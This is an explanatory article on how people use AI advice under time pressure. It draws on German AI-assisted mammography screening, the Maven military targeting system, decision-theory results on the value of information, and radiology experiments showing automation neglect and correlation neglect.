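# Human decisions with AI advice under time pressure, when people keep the final say

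## What is AI decision support, and what does the human decide?

An AI decision support system is software that gives information or a recommendation to a person who makes the decision. Hospitals use these systems to read scans and estimate risks, and armed forces use them to sort surveillance data and pick out possible targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) adopts a definition in which an expert can accept or reject the algorithm's suggested solution. The formal right to accept, change or reject the advice is called retained autonomy. Even with retained autonomy, whether the advice improves the decision depends on how people use it, often under time pressure.

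### A scan and a target

In Germany's breast-screening programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's four X-ray images. If either finds something suspicious, both meet a head radiologist in a consensus conference, which can recall the woman for ultrasound or other tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied an AI system called Vara MG at twelve of the programme's sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Radiologists could open any examination in the AI viewer or their usual software.

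The viewer gave two kinds of advice. It tagged examinations that the software rated as highly unsuspicious as "normal" in the worklist, before anyone had read them. For examinations rated as highly suspicious, the radiologist first read the images without advice. The viewer showed an alert, which Vara calls the safety net, only if the radiologist judged the examination "unsuspicious". The alert marked the suspect region, and the radiologist had to look again and accept or reject it.

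For each of 260,739 women, at least one radiologist used the viewer. The alert appeared in 2,233 of those examinations, and radiologists accepted it in 1,077. Of these women, 541 were recalled and 204 had confirmed cancer. So when a radiologist accepts an alert, the case passes to colleagues who can still decide against a recall. When a radiologist rejects one, the case usually goes no further unless the other reader has seen something suspicious.

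The military case has more steps. One summer evening in 2020, soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps were looking at satellite images that an AI program had already scanned for targets. The program picked out one object and prompted the soldiers to confirm it. They agreed that it was a tank (a decommissioned one, since this was an exercise), and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher (OODA Loop, *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven*, 2024). The corps's first experiment with the software, that August, did not go especially well (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). Palantir's software, now called the Maven Smart System, has since spread to every US combatant command. Defense officials say they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*,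 2026).

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, reconstructs the steps from detecting a target to striking it, using public demonstrations and documents. Computer-vision models scan drone or satellite video and draw a yellow box around a possible target. Human analysts are responsible for checking the labels. A user selects the target, and an algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user can compare these options by time to strike, distance and fuel, then chooses one, orders the strike and watches the effect through surveillance feeds. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) studies a version in which the chain of command approves the request before a unit fires, and analysts examine the damage afterwards.

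Until the weapon is launched, the officer can dismiss the box, look at the object through another sensor, choose a different weapon or wait. It is much harder for the officer to change the earlier steps in the process. US Central Command's installation drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and an officer looking at a ranked list does not see the objects that the software never boxed. The radiologist can look for what the software missed, because the screen shows the same images that the software processed.

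### Informing, recommending and acting

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A system that informs people does only the first two stages. A system that recommends also proposes a choice. A system that acts also carries out that choice unless somebody stops it, so the person supervises the machine's decisions rather than making decisions with its help. Decision support includes only systems that inform or recommend.

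Both fields also have systems that act. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that Patriot and Aegis, air-defence systems that the United States deployed in the 1980s, engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators turn on their automatic mode. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* adds that automated air defences do this only within narrow limits that a human has set in advance. In medicine, Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a system that screens people with diabetes for damage to the retina. In a trial with 900 patients, it produced its result without a specialist rereading the images.

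A single product can fall into more than one of these categories. Maven's yellow box provides information, and its ranked list of weapons provides a recommendation. Even the box goes beyond plain data, though. Sánchez contrasts a laboratory analyser, which supplies a measurement for the doctor to interpret, with an AI system, which supplies the interpretation. Advice can also become a decision without any change to the software, as the German "normal" tag shows. Eisemann and colleagues worked out a hypothetical scenario in which radiologists never read the tagged examinations, 56.7% of the total, so the same tag would be the final verdict.

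Where the AI sits in the workflow also determines who can reject its advice. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* summarises the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which the two radiologists did not see the AI result. Any examination above a set risk score went to the consensus conference, even if neither radiologist had selected it. Only the conference could therefore reject the AI's advice.

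### Right and wrong advice, followed and rejected

Advice can be right or wrong, and the person can follow it or override it, which means deciding against it. That gives four outcomes.

| | The person follows the advice | The person overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Justified reliance: a radiologist accepts an alert and the biopsy finds cancer | Under-reliance: a radiologist dismisses an alert that marked a real cancer |
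| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance: an officer approves a strike on a civilian lorry labelled as a launcher | Justified override: an officer recognises the lorry and dismisses the label |

The German figures give counts for some of these cells. Radiologists followed right advice when they accepted alerts that led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Another 20 cancers were found in examinations that the software had tagged "normal" but that still went to the consensus conference. In those cases radiologists overrode wrong advice or, in some cases, never saw it, since the second reader was not always using the AI viewer. Wrong decisions are harder to count. Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and any cancer they missed by doing so would be found only later, if at all.

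Over-reliance and under-reliance describe what happened in a case, while automation bias and algorithm aversion are tendencies that can produce them. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of commission, in which the person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In an error of omission, the person treats the lack of an alert as advice that nothing is wrong. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a system's advice even when there is evidence that it is more reliable than the alternative.

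A single mistake does not show that someone relies on advice too much or too little. A radiologist who follows a wrong alert after a careful second look may have faced an ambiguous image. The same person can also make both kinds of error. Someone who accepts four out of every five recommendations regardless of their merit will follow some wrong advice and reject some that is right. Accepting more recommendations across the board reduces wrongful rejections but increases wrongful acceptances, and accepting fewer does the reverse. To reduce both errors, the person has to tell right advice from wrong.

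Research on these tendencies predates current AI systems. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) traces automation bias to aviation, and the standard definitions go back to work by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka in the 1990s. The other starting point was industrial process control, where operators of power stations and chemical plants had long supervised machinery whose response could take minutes or hours to complete, according to a chapter from the National Academies Press. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a scale of levels of automation because, as a book chapter on O'Reilly's platform explains, people then tended to think that a system was either automated or not. In 1992 John Lee and Neville Moray found that people rely on automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves, a trade-off that is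 still central to much of the field.

### How far advice moves a person

Where the answer is a number, researchers can measure influence more finely than by counting acceptances. The person gives a first estimate, sees the advice and gives a final estimate. Nigel Harvey and Ilan Fischer introduced the usual measure, the weight of advice, in 1997:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

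Suppose a pathologist looks at a tissue image and judges that 40% of the cells are tumour cells. The software estimates 60%, and the pathologist settles on 45%. The weight of advice is (45 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 0.25, which means the pathologist moved a quarter of the way towards the software's estimate. Staying at 40% would give 0, and adopting 60% would give 1. A final answer of 35% would give −0.25, a move away from the advice, which can be a sign of distrust. An answer of 65%, which goes past the advice, would give 1.25.

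The measure has gaps, several of which Rosbach and colleagues list. It is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is then zero. Many studies clip values below 0 or above 1, which can hide the people who reacted most strongly. Averages can also mislead, since a mean of 0.5 might occur because everyone moved halfway toward the advice or because half the group adopted it fully and the rest ignored it.

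More important, the weight of advice measures influence, not accuracy. The pathologist's move to 45% made the answer worse if the true share of tumour cells was 40%, but was too small if the true share was 60%. Rosbach and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that moving halfway towards the advice is generally rational when it is well meant and independent of one's own estimate. That can hold only if the adviser and the person advised are about equally accurate; a much more accurate adviser's estimate should get more than half the weight. For yes-or-no choices, such as whether to recall a patient or approve a strike, researchers often simply count how often people change a correct first answer after receiving wrong advice. This also requires a record of the first answer.

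### Good decisions and real choices

A decision is good if it made sense given what the person knew, or could have found out in the time available. The outcome also depends on chance, so a good decision can turn out badly. Across the whole German breast screening study, 14.9% of recalls led to a cancer diagnosis. The other recalls, about six in seven, were not mistakes, because an unnecessary ultrasound does far less harm than a missed tumour. Similarly, an officer who approves a strike without looking at the evidence has decided badly even if the target proves to be genuine. The table above sorts cases by whether the advice was right, which often becomes clear only afterwards, so the table alone is not enough to judge whether the person decided well.

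Retained autonomy also differs from effective discretion, which is the time, information, skill and authority that a person needs to reject wrong advice for a reason. A doctor may be free to override every recommendation and still have no way to tell which ones to override. *Automation complacency* (Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "decision substitution" for products that are sold as decision support but in effect replace the decision, because no clinician could assess the grounds for their advice in a reasonable time. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, made a similar point about military AI to a US congressional commission in September 2026, saying that an approval button does not by itself demonstrate control (Military Times, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). There is still disagreement about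 how much discretion is enough.

### Where the time pressure comes from

Time pressure means having less time than the task would take unhurried. It can come from a deadline, a caseload or an opponent's speed.

The task has a deadline. For example, stroke treatment works only within a limited time, and US planners of daily air sorties work to a 72-hour timetable.

People with a large caseload have less time for each decision. Screening radiologists interpret hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer, and *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that a shortage of experienced readers makes double reading hard to sustain in several countries. In the German study, the median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations tagged "normal", 30 seconds for untagged ones and 99 seconds for those in the safety-net group. The "normal" tag may have sped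 up the reading, or those examinations may just have been easier to read; the researchers could not time the readings done without AI. Software can also raise the number of decisions that an organisation expects from its staff. Probasco reports that Army leaders hoped Maven would help firing units choose or dismiss a thousand targets in an hour. If a cell of twenty people, as in the corps's exercises, shared that work evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per target.

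An opponent's speed matters mainly in war. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* quotes Admiral Brad Cooper explaining that US forces use AI tools against Iran to make decisions "faster than the enemy can react". This pressure has no natural limit, unlike the pressure of a clinic's waiting list, because when one side speeds up, the other has less time to decide and must speed up too.

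Medicine and war also differ in how much people can learn afterward about whether a decision was correct. A recalled woman has further tests, and the radiologists can learn whether the suspicion was correct. They also get some feedback on the women they did not recall, though it is slower and less complete. After a strike, surveillance may show that the weapon hit the object in the box but not whether the object was labeled correctly. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International told the same congressional commission that the US military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to the wrongful targeting of civilians.

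Errors are also easier to reverse in screening than in military strikes. A consensus conference can drop a false alarm before the woman hears of it, and the next screening round may catch a missed tumour, though perhaps at a worse stage. Nobody can undo a strike once it has landed. A decision not to strike is easier to revisit, at least until the target moves or attacks.

Finally, unlike a tumour, an enemy has every reason to hide, plant decoys and learn what the software detects. Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics, told the commission that small changes in the input to a statistical AI system can produce substantially different outputs. In a hospital such changes come from a new machine or a different group of patients, but on a battlefield the enemy may make them on purpose.

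## Can better information lead to worse decisions?

Accurate advice can make people's decisions worse, even if they keep the final say. It is a theorem of decision theory that advice never worsens the decisions of an ideal reasoner who can disregard it, but real people often fail to meet the theorem's assumptions.

### Why free information cannot hurt an ideal reasoner

The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967, in a three-page note answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a probability based on more evidence should guide action better than one based on less. The idea is older. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a forerunner in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician. Ramsey's *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990) contains another proof, in a note that a scholar found in a Cambridge archive in 1986, decades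 after Ramsey's death.

Ahmed and Salow illustrate the proof in *Don't Look Now* with a bet on a horse. Suppose a bettor can win or lose $1 and gives the horse an even chance, so the bet is worth nothing on average. Before deciding, she can hear a free tip. She thinks the tip is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable, and that the horse has a 70% chance of winning after a favourable tip and a 30% chance after an unfavourable one. If she bets only after a favourable tip, she expects to gain 40 cents half the time and nothing otherwise, or 20 cents overall.

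The same reasoning works for any decision. Without the tip, she has to choose one act for all cases, and she picks the one with the highest expected value. With the tip, she can choose a separate act for each message she might hear. She could still choose the same act whatever the message, which would leave her exactly where she was before. So the best plan that uses the tip is worth at least as much as the best plan without it. If v(a, m) is the chance of message m multiplied by the expected value of act a once m has arrived, then:

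sum over m of [max over a of v(a, m)] ≥ max over a of [sum over m of v(a, m)]

The two sides are equal if the same act is best after every message. If the horse had an 80% chance after a favourable tip and 60% after an unfavourable one, she would bet either way, and the tip would be worth nothing to her.

In *Comparison of Experiments*, the statistician David Blackwell (1951) asked when one source of information is better than another for every possible decision. He defined a source as more informative if it allows every result that the other source allows. He connected this to a simpler test, whether someone could produce the poorer source by adding random noise to the richer one. For example, if an adviser is right 90% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no, flipping one in eight of the answers at random would reduce the accuracy to 80%. A scan together with an AI's reading of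 it also counts as more informative than the scan alone, because the doctor can ignore the reading.

The theorem assumes that the person updates correctly by following Bayes' rule, which revises a probability according to how likely the new evidence would be if each possible answer were true. It also assumes that the information is free, which for Ahmed and Salow means that getting it takes no money or time and gives up no other opportunities. Finally, it assumes that getting the information doesn't change the situation, as it may when a drone sent for a second look at a missile launcher prompts the crew to drive away.

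The person also needs a view of how reliable the advice is. The theorem applies even if the tipster is bad, as long as the bettor has an opinion about how good he is. But the gain it guarantees is an expected gain, calculated from her own probabilities, which may be wrong. If the tipster is in fact guessing, she expects to gain 20 cents a race but on average gains nothing. If he is wrong more often than right, she loses money on average by following his tips.

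*The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) showed that the result still holds when the evidence is itself uncertain, as when a radiologist thinks that a shadow is probably a mass. Ahmed and Salow offer a counterexample, a clock with one hand and 60 unmarked positions. If the hand is at 53, a quick glance shows only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those numbers are even, so a person who glances will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the number is even, and she will lose because 53 is odd. The same thing happens at every odd position, so she would do better not to look. The example depends on the disputed claim that people cannot always tell exactly what their evidence is. Someone who knew that her glance had left 52, 53 and 54 open could work out that the hand was at 53, the middle position.

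### A person at 80% and an AI at 90%

Suppose a person answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and an AI answers it correctly 90% of the time. Their errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to be wrong when the person is wrong. Out of 100 cases, the results are:

| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person is right** | 72 | 8 |
| **The person is wrong** | 18 | 2 |

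The person and the AI disagree in 26 of the 100 cases, and the AI is right in 18 of those. If the person always follows the AI, she gets 90 cases right. If she overrides it in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she gets 85 right on average. If she overrides it only when it is wrong, she gets 98 right. She cannot correct the last two by comparing answers, because she and the AI give the same wrong answer in each.

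Most people will fall somewhere between random and perfect overriding. Let w be the share of the 8 cases in which she overrides wrong advice, and r the share of the 18 in which she overrides right advice. Then:

cases right out of 100 = 90 + 8w − 18r

To do better than the AI alone, she must override it more than 18/8, or 2.25, times as often when it is wrong as when it is right. Suppose she overrides half of the wrong advice and 30% of the right advice. She can tell good advice from bad to some extent, but she gets only 88.6% right, slightly less than if she had never overridden the AI.

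The condition becomes harder to meet as the AI improves. If the AI is right 97% of the time, the person is right and the AI wrong in only 2.4 cases out of 100, while the reverse is true in 19.4. To meet the condition, the person then has to be about 8 times as likely to override the AI when it is wrong as when it is right.

In the original example, an ideal reasoner who knows only the two answers and the two accuracy rates should follow the AI in every disagreement, since it is right in 69% of them. The advice raises her accuracy from 80% to 90%, so the theorem holds. But her own opinion never changes the choice, so she does no better than the AI would alone.

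She can do better if she knows when her own judgement is strong. If half of the cases are clear to her, and she gets 95% of those and 65% of the others right, her average is still 80%. If the AI is right 90% of the time in both groups, she should trust herself in the clear cases and the AI in the rest, which gives 92.5%. If the AI is right 97% of the time in both groups, knowing which cases are clear doesn't help her, because the AI is more accurate than she is even in those.

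These figures treat all errors as equally bad, which is often wrong. Suppose an AI recommends 26 strikes that an officer doubts, and it is right about 18 of the targets. If hitting a wrong target is ten times as bad as failing to hit a right one, the officer should cancel all 26. That would make the decisions less accurate but prevent much more harm than it caused.

### Counting the same evidence twice

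An ideal reasoner also has to know how much of the advice repeats what she already knows. Suppose a doctor starts from even odds, looks at a scan, and thinks there is an 80% chance of disease. The AI looks at the same scan and also gives 80%. If the two opinions were independent, each would multiply the odds by four, making them 16 to 1, or a 94% chance of disease. If both rest on the same features of the scan, the second opinion adds nothing and the chance is still 80%. Treating opinions as independent when they partly share their information is called correlation neglect.

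This mistake can make free and accurate advice harmful. Suppose a treatment is so risky that a doctor should give it only if the chance of disease is above 90%. Working alone, she puts the chance at 80% and rightly withholds the treatment. When the AI agrees with her, she believes the chance is 94% and gives the treatment, but one in five of the patients she treats this way does not have the disease.

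People can update incorrectly in ways other than correlation neglect. In *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, Whitmeyer (2023) studied a broad class of rules that distort the correct probabilities in the same way for every source of information. Bayes' rule is the only one in that class under which extra information never hurts and always helps with at least one decision.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, worked out when correlation neglect does enough damage to outweigh the benefit of advice. For common measures of error, they proved that:

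gain from assistance = value of what the AI adds to the person's information − penalty for using the advice badly

If the penalty is larger than the value, the person does worse with the AI than without it. The value depends on what the AI adds, which can differ greatly from how well it performs alone. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag means a 6.5% chance of disease, but two independent flags mean 83%, which could be enough to justify treatment that neither flag would justify alone. If both flags come from the same misleading shadow, the second adds no information, and a doctor who took them as independent would believe the chance was 83% when it was still 6.5%.

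In the model of correlation neglect, the world contains many small clues about some quantity, such as the size of a tumour. The person and the AI have each seen some of them. The overlap, written λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If the AI uses ten clues and the person already knows six of them, λ is 0.6. The person knows how accurate each source is but treats the two as independent.

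The model measures accuracy by precision, which is one divided by the variance of an estimate's errors. Let P be the precision of background knowledge, H that of the person's evidence and A that of the AI's. With T = P + H + A, the average squared errors are:

- person alone: 1 / (P + H)
- AI alone: 1 / (P + A)
- person with AI: 1/T + 2λA/T²

The term 1/T is the error the person would have if the two sources really were independent. The other term is the extra error the overlap causes, partly because the AI adds less new information and partly because the person counts the shared clues twice.

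If less than half of the AI's evidence repeats what the person knows, the person decides better with assistance than alone, however weak the AI is. If more than half does, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and assistance helps only when A exceeds (P + H)(2λ − 1). The table applies the formulas to a person whose background knowledge and evidence are equally precise. The thresholds compare the precision of the AI's evidence with the precision of the person's evidence.

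| Overlap | What gives the smallest error as the AI improves |
|---|---|
| 45% | Person with AI until the AI's precision is 1.55 times the person's, then AI alone |
| 67% | Person alone up to 0.68 times, person with AI up to 1.10 times, then AI alone |
| 85% | Person alone until the AI's precision matches the person's, then AI alone |

At 85% overlap, the person and the AI together never do best, however good the AI is. At 67%, they do best only within a narrow range of AI quality. In all three cases, a sufficiently good AI does better alone, because the person keeps double-counting the shared evidence. An ideal reasoner in the same model avoids this problem because she can always extract what is new in the AI's evidence and combine it with her own.

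The harm in these examples is modest. The weak AI raises the person's squared error by at most about 2% at 67% overlap and about 7% at 85%. The harm can be greater when a decision depends on a threshold, as in the treatment example, because slight overconfidence can change the action completely.

The model also assumes that people never learn to correct for overlap. Amin and colleagues suggest that training or better interfaces could reduce the problem. They cite experiments in which people neglected correlation, including one with radiologists, but leave measuring overlap in real workplaces to later research. For a fixed task, they expect overlap to stay roughly constant as AI systems improve, unless the systems gain access to new kinds of data or people shift their attention to other evidence.

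### When checking is not free

Even someone who updates perfectly has to spend effort reading the advice and comparing it with the evidence. According to Wheeler, the usual defence of the theorem is that apparent exceptions overlook something people give up in order to learn. Once that is counted, the person faces an ordinary trade-off between a better choice and the effort of making it.

The more accurate the AI is, the more checks it takes to catch one of its errors. In the 80/90 example, a person who rechecks all 26 disagreements and judges every one correctly catches 8 errors, or about one for every three checks. With the 97% AI, there are about 22 disagreements and only 2.4 errors to catch, so she needs about nine checks per error. A person who checks a very accurate AI less often may therefore be using her time sensibly, especially when a deadline means that time spent on one case leaves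 less for another. Whether she is depends on how serious the remaining errors are.

The theorem also requires that she can ignore the advice and decide as well as she would have without it. This may be hard once she has seen it. A radiologist who has seen a box around a shadow cannot look at the image as if the box had never appeared. The German screening software described earlier largely avoids this with its alerts by showing them only after the radiologist has made a first judgement.

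### When the AI's quality is uncertain

The calculations so far apply to a person who knows how accurate the AI is. Underestimating or overestimating its accuracy can lead to worse decisions. In the 80/90 example, someone who believes that the AI is right only 75% of the time will reject its advice in every disagreement and stay at 80%. If the AI is instead right 70% of the time and she believes it is right 90% of the time, she will follow it and fall from 80% to 70%.

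Experience corrects such beliefs, but slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 participants worked on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images with a simulated AI whose accuracy the researchers had set separately for each task. On each case, participants could accept the AI's output or act on their own. They changed their beliefs about the AI's accuracy in the right direction, but by only about half as much as Bayes' rule required.

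People also carried their impressions of the AI from one task to the next. Those who believed its accuracy was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one task started the next with a belief about 3 points higher. In this experiment, the AI's accuracy in one task had no bearing on its accuracy in another. Some carry-over may be reasonable elsewhere, since a well-made system may be good at all the jobs it does. The experiment used everyday tasks, so it does not show how quickly specialists learn about a tool they use daily.

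Uncertainty about an AI's accuracy causes trouble even for someone who reasons perfectly. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (July 2026) consider a person who makes a forecast and then sees one from an AI. She can ask the AI for as many forecasts as she likes, so she knows how its forecasts relate to her own, but she doesn't know how closely the AI's forecasts follow the truth because checking is slow or expensive. For instance, a scientist can ask a language model to predict the results of hundreds of experiments but can run only a few.

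The person wants a rule for combining her forecasts with the AI's that will do better than her own judgement at every level of AI quality she considers possible. If she knew the AI's quality exactly, she could gain from any new information in its forecasts. Without that knowledge, she can still be sure of a gain if the AI's forecasts follow the truth to some minimum degree and its errors are not positively correlated with hers, meaning that the two do not tend to err in the same direction on the same cases.

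When the errors are positively correlated, the condition for a guaranteed gain is:

shared error < minimum signal in the AI's forecasts × share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is noise

Here the shared error is the largest covariance that the person considers possible between her errors and the AI's, and the minimum signal is the smallest covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth. So if the person and the AI share more of their errors, the AI has to be better or the person worse. Byun and Wilder describe this as a move towards automation, since the person then relies on the AI mainly because her own judgement is weak.

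They then compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, two OpenAI language models, and found that errors were positively correlated in both of their datasets. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events with 7,383 human forecasts, the correlation was 0.963, out of a maximum of 1. For predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments, it was 0.216. The ForecastBench figure may partly reflect events that nobody could have foreseen, because when something unlikely happens, everyone who thought it unlikely is wrong in the same direction.

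Byun and Wilder also tried to make the models' errors less like people's, for example by telling a model to argue against the obvious answer or look for factors others might miss. Only one of the twelve combinations of prompt and task made the correlation negative. In that case, combining the human and model forecasts reduced the squared error by about 6% compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone.

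Shared errors would also make it harder for the person to improve on the AI in the 80/90 example. Suppose both are wrong in 6 cases out of 100, instead of the 2 expected if their errors were independent. The AI is then right in 14 disagreements and the person in 4. Even perfect overriding would give only 94% accuracy, and to beat the AI alone, the person must be more than 3.5 times as likely to override it when it is wrong as when it is right.

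Errors plausibly overlap in a similar way when a radiologist and an AI read the same image, but forecasting data cannot show how much. The correlations may also differ for newer models. Requiring a guaranteed gain is also cautious. Someone who accepts some risk of doing worse could still gain on average from an AI whose quality she is unsure about.

### Three standards of success

Whether advice has worked depends on the comparison. Amin and colleagues call it augmentation when a person with AI does better than the person alone. If the person with AI does better than both the person alone and the AI alone, the result is complementarity.

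In the 80/90 example, the person who overrides half of the disagreements at random gets 85% right, compared with 80% for her alone and 90% for the AI alone. If the law requires a doctor to make the decision, the AI has helped. If the hospital could have let the software decide, keeping the doctor in charge has lowered accuracy, though there may be other reasons to do so. If the doctor were instead right 90% of the time and the AI 80%, a joint result of 85% would be better than the AI alone but worse than the doctor alone.

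Someone who overrides the AI only when it is wrong gets 98% of cases right and achieves complementarity. The person who knows which cases are clear to her also achieves it, with 92.5% right, because her overrides depend on something the AI's answer does not already reflect. Complementarity is hard to achieve in practice, and Byun and Wilder cite a 2024 review of experiments that typically did not show it.

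A trial that compares doctors with and without AI advice can show only whether the advice helps them. Researchers must also score the AI alone on the same cases to find out whether doctors using its advice do better than the AI.

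## Do doctors diagnose better with AI advice?

In most of the trials below from 2025 or later, doctors who could ignore an AI's advice diagnosed better with it than without it. Doctors with AI advice did not clearly do better than the AI alone in any trial that tested both. Earlier results were less encouraging. In a large radiology experiment, the advice did not improve radiologists' diagnoses on average, even though the AI was more accurate than most of them.

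### An experiment with 227 radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2023) reports an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford's hospitals. With each X-ray, the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. Because the researchers varied the predictions and the history separately, they could measure how useful each was and whether having one made the other more useful.

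The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019 trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gave a probability for each finding on a list, based on the image alone, so only the radiologists could see the patient's history. Most of them worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and about 60% had used AI tools before. They had no time limit and spent an average of 2.8 minutes per patient. For each finding, they gave a probability and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

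The researchers used three designs. In the largest, 159 radiologists read a different set of patients under each of the four conditions. Another 33, from a Vietnamese hospital group, read the same 60 patients under every condition, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier answers. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The two smaller designs show how a radiologist's opinion of the same patient changes with the AI's prediction.

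Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five chest specialists at Mount Sinai. The specialists read every case, and the researchers counted a finding as present if the panel's average probability was above 50%. The specialists saw the clinical history as well as the X-ray, which made the test harder for an AI that saw only the X-ray.

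The main results cover two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. The AI alone scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means ranking every patient with the finding above every patient without it. An ideal combination of a radiologist's reading and the AI's would have scored 0.88.

When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18.3%, but their answers came no closer, on average, to the panel's. The clinical history did bring their answers 4.0% closer to the panel's, so they could evidently use extra information.

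The gains and losses from AI advice cancel out in the average. The advice brought radiologists closer to the panel's assessment when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, but moved them further from it when the AI gave a mid-range probability. It also helped radiologists who would have been unsure without it and harmed those who would have been confident, and usually right, that nothing was there.

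### How the researchers identified the mistakes

To find out why uncertain predictions made the radiologists less accurate, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what an ideal reasoner would have believed. They paired readings made without the AI with the AI predictions that the radiologists had not seen, and used a machine-learning model to estimate how often the panel found the condition for each combination. They then compared those estimates with what the same radiologists reported when they saw the AI's predictions.

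The comparison uses log-odds, the logarithms of the odds, so that pieces of evidence add up instead of multiplying:

log-odds with the AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × log-odds from the radiologist's own reading

For an ideal reasoner, b and d both equal 1, and the "evidence from the AI" includes only what the AI adds to her own reading. In the best-fitting version of the model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight and their own reading nearly full weight. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect.

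Giving the AI's advice too little weight cannot explain the harm, though. Someone who makes only that mistake still does better than without the advice, because she moves in the right direction but not far enough. The researchers also tested whether radiologists treated the AI's reading as independent of their own, a form of correlation neglect. The test compared versions of the model that either allowed for what the radiologist had already seen when calculating the AI's evidence or ignored it. The version that ignored it fitted far better, and statistical tests rejected the others.

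An invented example shows how the two mistakes combine. Suppose that 10% of patients have a finding, a radiologist estimates a 50% chance after studying an X-ray, and the AI then gives 30%. On its own, the AI's figure looks like evidence for the finding because it is well above 10%. A radiologist who treated the AI as independent and gave it full weight would raise her estimate to 79%. With weights of 0.26 and 0.88, she would raise it to 59%. But suppose the AI usually gives a much higher figure than 30% when the radiologist's estimate is 50% and the finding is real. Then the AI's 30% is a reason to lower her estimate, but she has raised it.

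The data show this pattern. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their own estimates on average, while an ideal reasoner would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the readings by what correlation neglect should do to them:

| What treating the AI as independent should do | Share of readings | Change in distance from the panel, on a scale of 0 to 1 |
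|---|---|---|
| Move the radiologist the right way, but not too far | 25.1% | 0.095 closer |
| Move the radiologist the right way, perhaps too far | 52.4% | 0.032 further away |
| Move the radiologist the wrong way | 22.5% | 0.042 further away |

Weighted by their shares, the three changes add up to almost nothing, which matches the missing average gain.

Fear of lawsuits, which the researchers also considered, cannot be the whole explanation. It might make radiologists raise their estimates but never lower them, and they did lower them when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. The experiment cannot distinguish faulty reasoning from correct reasoning based on a mistaken idea of how the AI works. The researchers also had not registered this part of the analysis in advance, unlike the main comparison. The radiologists were new to this AI and had only a short introduction and fifty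 example cases, so the weights may not hold for people who have used a tool for years.

### Which radiologists gained

About 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. An earlier analysis of 140 of the radiologists concluded that accuracy without the AI did not consistently predict who would benefit. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalyzed all 227 and measured accuracy on 15 findings instead of two. Average accuracy rose from 90.09% without the AI to 90.61% with it.

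Martin added a measure of the gap between each radiologist's average confidence and their accuracy. For example, someone who is 98% sure on average but right 90% of the time has a gap of 8 points. As the theory predicts, among radiologists of similar accuracy, those with smaller gaps gained more from the AI. Among those with similar gaps, the less accurate gained more.

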